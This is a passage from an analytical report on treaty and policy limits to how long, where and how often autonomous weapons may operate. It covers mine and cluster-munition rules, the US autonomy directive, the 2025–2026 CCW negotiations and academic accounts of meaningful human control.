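- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Unlike the 1996 protocol, the convention sets no permitted failure rate. It requires the two mechanisms and also limits the damage if they fail. If one submunition in ten failed, as in the worst estimate from Lebanon, a hundred M85 shells with fifty submunitions each would leave about 500 duds. A hundred shells with nine each, the convention's maximum, would leave about 90, and these would be heavier and easier to find. The M85 does not meet the convention's requirements on number and weight, however reliable its fuze is.

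The cap on submunitions applies to each munition and not to the whole barrage, so an army could fire a thousand compliant shells and release 9,000 submunitions. A limit on how many strikes each autonomous weapon can make would have the same weakness if it didn't also limit how many weapons can operate together.

The third condition suggests that more autonomy does not always mean less control. A submunition that detects and engages a target object comes close to the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2008 states treated that ability as a safeguard, because the alternative was to scatter explosives over an area and hit whatever was there. They accepted it only together with limits on the number of submunitions and how long they could stay live.

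### Why most states banned anti-personnel mines anyway

By the time of the M85 study, most states had decided that timers were not enough for anti-personnel mines. In 1997, a year after the amended protocol, they concluded the Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines, with no exception for those that self-destruct. During the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for self-destructing mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

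Supporters of the ban had practical objections to timers. Some mines would always fail to self-destruct, and clearance teams would still have to search the whole field because nobody could tell which ones had failed. Exempting advanced mines would also have favoured rich armies and left poorer states with little reason to give up their cheap mines.

The most important objection for autonomous weapons is that even a mine with a perfectly working timer cannot tell a soldier from a child while it is live. Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and sets every timer to the protocol's 30-day maximum. The mines are then live for a total of 300,000 mine-days. Even if 1,000 of them fail to self-destruct, the most the protocol allows, and stay live until their back-ups disable them on day 120, they add only 90,000 mine-days. More than three quarters of the danger in those four months therefore comes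 from mines that are working as designed. Shorter timers would reduce that danger, but they would not make the mines any better at recognising civilians.

The same reasoning supports the ICRC's choice to ban autonomous weapons that target people instead of merely limiting how long they run.

Five countries have since left the convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced their withdrawal in June 2025 and were out by the end of December. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and cited the military threat from it. Ukraine, already at war, declared in 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

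These departures weaken the ban, but they don't revive the case for timers. The five governments wanted a means of slowing an invasion and judged that this justified weakening the ban. They did not argue that self-destructing mines had become safe for civilians. They are still bound by the 1996 rules of Amended Protocol II, which require any anti-personnel mines they lay to have timers or lie inside a marked, protected and monitored area. A fenced area is the obvious choice for a minefield that guards a border for years, but it depends on the army holding its ground, which is hard to count on in an invasion.

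Having both treaties has been useful because a state that leaves the stricter one is still bound by the looser one, not just by the general law of war. That is some reason to write limits for autonomous weapons even where a ban looks preferable, though governments that favour a ban may worry that agreed limits would make the ban easier to leave.

### The American rule, in which the commander sets the limit

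The clearest existing limit on how long and where autonomous weapons in general may operate is one country's military policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, calls for testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that such weapons will complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

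The version that the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 mentioned only a timeframe. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, compares the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and concludes that under the newer one the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". He also notes that the testing requirement became weaker, because testing had to "ensure" in 2012 that weapons behaved as required and now must "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

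The valley munition cannot ask an operator for input, but it could satisfy the directive's rule by stopping when its time ran out or it reached the edge of its box. If the commander had intended a month-long search of the whole province, a munition that reliably kept to those limits would also satisfy the rule. The rule requires the weapon to stay within the commander's limit, but does not require that limit to be tight enough for her to judge the strikes beforehand, as the ICRC's proposal does. The directive separately requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much judgement is appropriate.

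The directive is fairly permissive in other ways. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the directive allows waivers, which Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to use sparingly. It also exempts from this review some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks and fire only at equipment. As with the fenced minefield, human supervision takes the place of a stricter control. The 2012 text required the supervisor to be at the same place as the weapon, where somebody could physically shut it down. According to Scharre, the 2023 text dropped this condition and allows supervision over a network.

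The directive does not apply to mines or autonomous cyber capabilities. The United States had accepted numerical limits for mines in Amended Protocol II, but its general policy on autonomy contains none.

A policy is also easier to change than a treaty. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that he was concerned about a rushed revision, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he objected in particular to the "compressed" schedule. His letter described the existing procedures as a way to make sure that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and can be stopped. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s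 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for a modest update to the directive's definitions, saying that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to have been published, so its wording is the latest that outsiders can examine. That is weak evidence that it is still in force, because the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and allows that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the directive changes, the sentence to compare is the one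 on timeframe and geographic area.

### Where states accepted a number

The exact rules each cover a narrow class of device and rely on something an engineer can build in and test, such as a clock, a battery or a broken cable. None depends on what the commander knew or intended. This makes them easier to apply than the American directive, but it also makes it easier for new weapons to fall outside them, as the influence mine fell outside the rules of 1907.

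Governments accepted these limits partly because their armed forces gave up little military advantage. A drifting mine can sink the ships of the navy that laid it, and a torpedo that has missed its target has no further use. A scattered minefield can block an army's own advance a few weeks later. But for weapons meant to stay active for a long time, such as anchored mines at sea and anti-vehicle mines on land, governments insisted on qualifying phrases like "utmost" and "to the extent feasible".

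The two bans are at most partial exceptions. They covered weapons that many armies valued, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and some states that did join left once they expected to need the weapons.

This suggests that states will most easily agree to limit how long autonomous weapons may operate where the limit barely constrains anyone. A small loitering munition runs out of fuel or battery within hours, so a cap somewhat above its endurance would not restrict its owner and would protect few civilians. The same cap would matter far more for an underwater vehicle or a solar-powered aircraft that can wait for months, and the armed forces that expect to own such systems have the most reason to refuse it.

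## What have states agreed about these limits, and what have they refused?

In September 2026, the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires control and human judgement, and they adopted a list of measures for exercising them. They have not agreed to a treaty, or to any maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. Successive drafts of the list included limits on duration and area, but only as general measures, with each armed force setting its own limits. In November, the parties gave themselves until 2028 to turn this work into an "instrument", but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

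### The wording up to December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts' 2023 consensus report already mentioned limiting a weapon's types of targets and the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later that year, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant the group would draft the content first and leave open whether it would become a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, compiled the draft as a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions.

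The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements";
- a safeguard against the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
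- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or both;
- a defined perimeter for its operation, and use only against military objects.

The safeguard on mission parameters supports the limits on time and area. If the munition in the valley could extend its own search after finding no radar in 90 minutes, the commander's limit would barely constrain it. A self-destruct mechanism would satisfy the measure on deactivation, even if nobody could call the weapon back.

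All five measures are worded with "should", which in diplomatic drafting normally expresses a recommendation that a state may decline, while "must" and "shall" normally express a duty. Under a later paragraph, states "must" take the measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons, but this would only require a government to consider a time limit, not to set one. The rolling text was a draft for a report, so it did not yet bind any state.

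The text was firmer in prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Suppose the commander sent her munition to search a whole province for a month. Failing to set a tighter limit would only depart from a recommendation. She would break the prohibition only if the munition's effects could not be anticipated and limited. An investigator could check in minutes whether the mission file set a time limit, but proving that the effects could not be anticipated would mean reconstructing what the commander knew about the province and how the munition was likely to behave there.

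Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that In den Bosch presented his changes to observers at an online consultation on 28 January 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that he had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December text instead called for the people responsible to be able to anticipate and control the effects.

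### The July draft and what the ICRC wanted to add

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July. Paragraph 36 still included restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement its representative Bonnie Docherty gave to the group. The draft also restored the language on predictability. However, it no longer restricted the weapons to military objects, and it apparently dropped the defined perimeter along with that restriction.

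The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It urged states to keep the measures in paragraph 36 at their existing level of detail and proposed two additions.

One proposal was to ban weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words come from the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC pointed to the problem of recognising surrender, and also argued that police forces might adopt such weapons and that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

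The other would have restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These are unlikely to stop being lawful targets during a search, so without the restriction, keeping the search short matters more.

The ICRC proposed no figures for duration or area.

### The argument over the measures in September

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. By the second day, in den Bosch had put a new version on the screen that split paragraph 36 into several paragraphs and left out the number of engagements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial transcript of that afternoon's debate, produced by speech-recognition software, so the wording of remarks may be slightly off.

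The ICRC's delegate gave the clearest explanation of why the draft measures set no limits in hours or square kilometres. Every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, the delegate said, but their details vary from case to case. Since the draft sets no thresholds, the ICRC concluded that states could not also make the measures optional, "lest they become meaningless". This seems right, because an optional rule with no maximum would leave a commander free to do whatever she had already planned.

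Several governments nevertheless wanted more freedom. Israel proposed that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list, which it regarded as examples of practical tools. Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. In den Bosch responded with an opening line that Norway's delegate described as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which the delegate thought "quite clever". The line let the group move on, but whoever applies the text will still have to decide whether the measures are required.

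China objected most directly to the limits themselves. Its delegate called the language on scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and asked to keep only the reference to types of targets. China argued that an attack's legality depended on whether it complied with principles such as distinction, and that armed forces could comply in different ways on different battlefields.

The United States was willing to keep a reference to these limits, and suggested mentioning measures that "define or restrict the scale, duration, and geographic scope" of a weapon's operation. It also found the chair's verb "can" too weak, since people must limit a weapon's effects where IHL requires it. But the American wording tied the limits to the requirements of existing law, so a commander who could keep the expected harm to civilians within the law without a time limit would not need one.

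The American delegate also objected to the requirement that someone be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". The United States preferred Amended Protocol II's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines, that the weapon should stop, to the extent feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. The army that launched the weapon would decide when that point had come, as it does with mines.

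States' positions on these limits did not always match their positions on human control more broadly. China wanted human control to be a "core element" of the text but asked to delete the references to duration and area. The United States wanted a looser text on control overall, but its wording included both.

There was a smaller dispute over the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed its deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it, but thought that limiting how many strikes a weapon could make before someone had to reauthorise it was a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. The case for a cap is stronger if each engagement counts as a separate attack, as the ICRC holds.

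### Does a judgement before launch suffice?

The longest argument that afternoon was about what a person must be able to do after launch. The chair's wording let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they had determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Ireland wanted them to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The commander could launch the munition into the valley under the chair's wording after careful planning. She would struggle to meet Ireland's requirement, because the munition has no radio link and she can do nothing for 90 minutes after launch.

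Singapore replied that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and added that an autonomous weapon's own software could abort an attack at any stage. Israel feared that even the chair's proviso would require a human determination for each use, which in its view IHL does not require.

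Supporters of the Irish approach denied that they were asking for constant supervision. Norway said that a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, and that the duty of constant care sometimes requires one after launch. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the obligation no matter what the weapon could then do.

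The delegates even disagreed about word order. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and in den Bosch changed this to "control and human judgement". Britain supported the change because it saw controls exercised by humans as only part of a broader set. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Belgium reminded the other delegates that many states had originally wanted "meaningful human control" and had already given that up.

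### What survived the last night

In den Bosch issued a revised draft on the Thursday morning, with one paragraph removed completely. The December version had said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he left the subject for future negotiations because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" would have weakened duties that states already have.

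The group adopted its report the following night. In den Bosch later gave the date as Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch said the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported at the time that the text was not yet public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

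The final wording on duration and area is unconfirmed, because the participants' published accounts of the report do not quote it. The accounts do give some reason to think that a measure of this kind stayed in the text. Presenting the Thursday draft, in den Bosch described one measure as "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report". The transcript omits the letter that would identify the subparagraph, but the description fits the limits on targets, duration and scope.

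The lettering of the measures also suggests that the limits stayed in the text. On the Tuesday, the chain of command was (a), the limits were (b) and mission parameters were (c). In den Bosch then split the chain of command into two measures, which would have moved the limits to (c) and mission parameters to (d). In a United Nations transcript from shortly before adoption, Türkiye's delegate refers to mission parameters as 36(d), so there was still something at (c). After the meeting, Human Rights Watch did not list the limits among the losses, although four days earlier it had asked states to keep them. None of this shows whether the words "duration" and "geographical scope" remained, or whether the number of engagements was put back in.

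| Text | Duration and area | Number of engagements | Military objects only | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Included | Included | Included | Left out |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Included | Included | Left out | Included |
| Chair's wording, 1 September | Included | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Final report, 4–5 September | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Left out |

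Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, without saying which of them asked for which cut. The final report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, or to the design and development of the weapons. These cuts affect the limits even if the sentence on duration is intact. A commander can choose a sensible search time only if she can predict how the munition will behave, and she can set a timer only if the munition was built with one.

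Human Rights Watch also regretted that the report now covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. In den Bosch's summary, however, refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat broader.

Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood "control and human judgment" as adding no legal standard to existing IHL and as not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Norway, China and the ICRC had all made the point about constant control earlier in the week. Türkiye went further by reading "must" as reflecting duties that states already have, and as applying to each state only to the extent that its own treaties require. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of the detailed law on attacks.

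When Türkiye listed paragraphs that used "must", it did not include the one with the measures on control. The list was explicitly incomplete, but the omission suggests that those measures never became firm obligations.

### Whether existing law is enough

Later in September, delegates discussed the report at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Russia argued against new rules, according to a United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and that there was no convincing argument for adding preventive restrictions. Russia also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the humanitarian harm of war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

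Austria argued that states needed legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. It complained that a few delegations had brought the group fundamental changes at the last minute, and it saw no use in further discussion that did not aim at a treaty. A week earlier, Sri Lanka had warned that if the level of control required depends entirely on the operational context, an armed force can cite that context to justify lowering it.

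IHL already prohibits a reckless launch, as Russia says, but it can settle how long a weapon may search only if governments read it in roughly the same way. The September debate showed that they do not. The ICRC considers that the law requires a person to assess each attack. Israel, which like Russia considers existing IHL sufficient, told the expert group on 1 September that the law does not require human determination at all. Commanders following these two readings could study the same valley and reach different conclusions about whether they may launch.

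A treaty would not automatically fix this. If states had turned the December measures into binding law as written, a government would have had to set some limit on duration, but it could have chosen a generous one. The gain would have been modest but real, because somebody would have had to write the limit down and defend it.

### Two more years

Support for negotiations had grown quickly before the Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states that backed a joint call in September 2025 to begin negotiations based on the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

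The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, and the delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

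The parties agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and would also recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol to the CCW. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The article gives the agreed verb as "develop", while the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave it as "elaborate". This wording let states that oppose a treaty join the work without accepting a treaty as its goal.

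The group had also asked the conference to endorse its September text. Press reports of the outcome cover the new mandate, but it is unclear from them whether the parties endorsed the text. If they did not, a government that dislikes the wording on duration and area can reopen it more easily.

News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. She stressed that the path to one was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and again urged states to adopt binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch complained that it did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

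Nakamitsu and the campaigners were comparing the same decision with different alternatives. The group's mandate was ending, and without an agreement at the conference, the CCW might have had no process on autonomous weapons. But two more years of drafting is a poor result compared with the treaty that most parties wanted, especially since armed forces can keep fielding the weapons in the meantime.

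The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, has gone further. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee, the First Committee. According to Stop Killer Robots, it called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. At least 35 of those states must be outside the CCW, since it has only 128 parties. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December, but such resolutions are not binding.

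Supporters could use these numbers to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then set firmer limits on duration, area and scale without the consent of Russia or the United States. Russia has called work in other forums counterproductive and would probably not join the new treaty, just as it did not join the earlier two.

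## Does a short and narrow mission leave a human in meaningful control?

Many states wanted the phrase "meaningful human control" in the UN text but gave it up. It expresses the idea that a person should do more than switch a weapon on. Campaigners, military lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much more. On most accounts, a short search of a small area helps because the commander in the valley can then know more about what her munition might hit. This is not enough by itself, since she may misunderstand the munition or approve the launch without thinking. It is also not always necessary, since some weapons can run for weeks under good control.

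### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In March 2013 a British minister assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that searches for targets to one that fires at them using its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 responded in *Killer Robots* (2013) by asking the government to say what it meant by control.

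The group proposed three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has become a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Limits on time and place were part of the argument from the beginning. Article 36 noted that the usual legal case for ships' anti-missile guns rests on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling how long or where it works. But the ministry had given no guidance on how to set those parameters. Article 36 also argued that merely setting some parameters does not amount to sufficient control, because nobody envisages an autonomous weapon without any.

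The commander in the valley meets the second requirement when she launches the munition, and the third if her superiors and the courts can hold her to account. The first is harder to meet. She knows the target profile, so she knows why an object would become a target, but at launch no specific object has been selected. A smaller box reduces the number of candidates, but she still doesn't know which one the munition will strike.

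Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", but Moyes (2016) observes in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that others have used the term differently. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that without the words "over individual attacks", it becomes unclear whether people are supposed to control the weapon, its functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. The choice matters when limiting how long a weapon may operate. A navy that can switch a weapon off at any moment controls that weapon for as long as it runs, even if the weapon makes twenty attacks that nobody considered one by one.

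### What the commander must know, and whether she must be able to intervene

Moyes, who was Article 36's managing partner, developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff for a CCW meeting in April 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two situations that they consider unacceptable. In one, a machine applies force with no human control whatsoever. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that he should, without understanding what he is doing. They conclude that control over a technology depends on four things:

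- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- the user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings;
- a person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible;
- people are accountable to a certain standard.

A limit on duration or area mainly helps with information and predictability. Roff and Moyes treat predictability as a property of a weapon in a setting, so the same munition may be predictable over an empty valley and unpredictable over a town. Like the ICRC, they expect a longer search of a larger area to make outcomes harder to predict, so the 90-minute box helps the commander. The box doesn't fix a faulty sensor, poor training or a command structure in which nobody answers for mistakes, so Roff and Moyes want armed forces to build in control before, during and after the fighting.

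Their requirement for "timely" intervention allows anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene. Software that recognised a refugee column and aborted the strike could count. The munition's timer is a much weaker safeguard, because it ends the search on schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Roff and Moyes also hold that an autonomous weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. A munition that destroys itself in its first strike meets this rule automatically. They admit that the law does not settle how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be, so an army could call a month of strikes across a province a single attack and order it only once. Roff and Moyes would use the requirement for human control to resist this, by insisting that someone at the tactical level, close to the fighting, makes a legal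 judgement about each attack. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because human control requires attacks of limited size, but the proper size depends on what humans can control. A written limit on duration and area would avoid the circularity by setting a boundary for the attack that everyone could see.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from weapons that soldiers already use without controversy. Their account of meaningful human control has three components. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The third is that engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that properly trained operators can control it effectively.

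Horowitz and Scharre reject a general requirement that someone be able to recall the weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits, had proposed such a requirement in 2014, and also wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre object that nobody could recall a stone after throwing it, and that armies have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. A definition of control that hardly any weapon in history has met would not identify what is new about autonomy. On their account, the commander could be in control of the munition throughout its flight even without a radio link.

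The comparison with stones is less helpful for a 90-minute search, because a stone lands within seconds, near where someone aimed it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of an archer, whose control over an arrow depends partly on how long it flies and on what could go wrong in the meantime. The comparison with a homing missile falls short for a different reason, which is that the pilot knows which aircraft he fired at. The munition in the valley may strike long after launch, and nobody has chosen its target.

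Horowitz and Scharre do not need an explicit time limit to deal with this, because their requirement of sufficient information becomes harder to meet as the search gets longer. They do mention limits on time and geography among the features that make a weapon controllable. A commander who applied their test conscientiously would probably set limits much like the ICRC's.

### Weighing time, area and discernment

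Adam Cook, a lawyer in the U.S. Air Force, gives duration and area more prominence. In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), he proposes judging each weapon on time, geography and "discernment", meaning how well it distinguishes proper targets and circumstances before it strikes. Reviewers would weigh the three together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do very well on the rest.

Cook measures the time between the last moment when someone can abort or divert the attack and the last moment when the weapon could strike. For a weapon with a working radio link, that period may be much shorter than the mission. He discusses a submarine-hunting vessel planned by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which could reportedly hunt for up to 90 days without human contact. Cook suggests that it should check in regularly. If it had to contact an operator every 24 hours and stop if it got no answer,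 the mission could still last 90 days, but the longest period without control would be one day. A duration limit therefore needs to restrict the time between opportunities to intervene. Restricting the length of the whole mission is one way to do that, and the only way for a munition with no radio link.

The table applies Cook's factors to weapons he discusses and to the munition in the valley.

| Weapon | Longest time without control | Area | Discernment |
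|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine without a timer | No end | A few feet for each mine, but armies usually lay many | None |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch | Follows a target that the crew designated |
| Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition | Up to two and a half hours | A defined search area | Matches preset radar criteria |
| The valley munition | 90 minutes | 200 square kilometres | Matches radar emissions but cannot see bystanders |
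| DARPA's submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge stretches of ocean | Unknown when Cook wrote |

The air-to-air missile may cover more ground than the valley munition and still leave its user in better control, because a person designated the target and the flight lasts only minutes. Cook considers the type of area as well as its size, so a large stretch of open sea may rate better than a few city blocks.

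The munition in the valley falls somewhere in the middle. It would rate better if it could detect people near a radar, and worse if it had to search a whole province. But Cook gives no units or passing score, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the original mission passes.

Cook also lets the factors compensate for one another more freely than the ICRC does. He thinks anti-personnel mines would usually fail, but could pass if an army used them only where there were no civilians and removed them once the conflict ended or civilians began to arrive. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people has no such exception, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded even where there are no civilians.

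### Whether the weapon responds to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account in 2018. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if they can consider the reasons for and against it and act accordingly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate their two conditions:

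- *Tracking*: the system, including its human users, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects can be traced back to that understanding.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury responds to temperature but not to a change in humidity alone, so it tracks temperature and not humidity. The munition in the valley similarly tracks radar emissions. The commander uses it because a working enemy radar endangers her aircraft, and emissions are a fairly good sign of that danger. If the aircraft have all returned home, or a bus has stopped beside the radar, her reasons have changed, but the munition strikes anyway because the radar is still emitting.

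A time limit is a rough substitute for tracking whether the reason for the search still holds. If the search ends when the last aircraft is due to have crossed, the munition stops at about the time that reason disappears. This works when the aircraft cross on schedule, but the munition won't adjust if they are early or late. An area limit has the same strength and weakness. The commander can exclude the road because she expects civilians there, but the munition will not react if they take another route.

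Whether this satisfies the tracking condition depends on what counts as the system. The munition alone tracks the commander's reasons poorly, but the commander and munition together track them well until launch, because she can move the box or cancel the mission if she sees a refugee column in fresh images. After launch, they cannot respond to new information. A shorter mission shortens that period, but a radio link to a competent person would let them respond even on a longer mission. This is the best reason to think that a short duration is not strictly necessary for control.

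The tracing condition also helps explain why a short and narrow mission isn't sufficient either. Suppose planning software proposes a box and a five-minute search, and a tired officer who has never learned what else the profile matches approves both. This mission is far shorter than the one in the example, but the officer doesn't understand the risk. A designer of the munition might, but may know nothing about the valley. Because the tracing condition refers to "at least one" person, a distant engineer could qualify under a generous reading. For weapons, it seems more sensible to require that someone who understands both the munition and the valley take part in the launch.

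Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into engineering requirements. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four properties for designers, through discussions among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and others:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
- The humans and the AI have appropriate representations of the situation that are compatible with each other.
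- The responsibility of each person matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends an idea from automated driving, the "operational design domain", which defines the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. The commander's box and timer are a simple version of such a domain. A fuller one would include conditions such as "no civilians near the radar", which she cannot express as coordinates or minutes. The munition would also need to detect when such a condition no longer held.

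A limit on duration or area hardly affects the other properties. The commander may intend to strike enemy air-defence radar, but the munition's target profile specifies only a certain pattern of emissions, which a civilian harbour radar might share. A junior officer may get the blame for a strike despite having had no authority to refuse the launch. Records may include the 90-minute limit somebody entered but not the name of whoever judged it reasonable.

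Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used automated cars and AI-based hiring as their examples, not weapons. They developed the four properties through structured discussion and did not test whether systems that have them cause less harm. The properties are useful as a checklist, but the paper contains no evidence that a weapon with all four would be under adequate control in combat.

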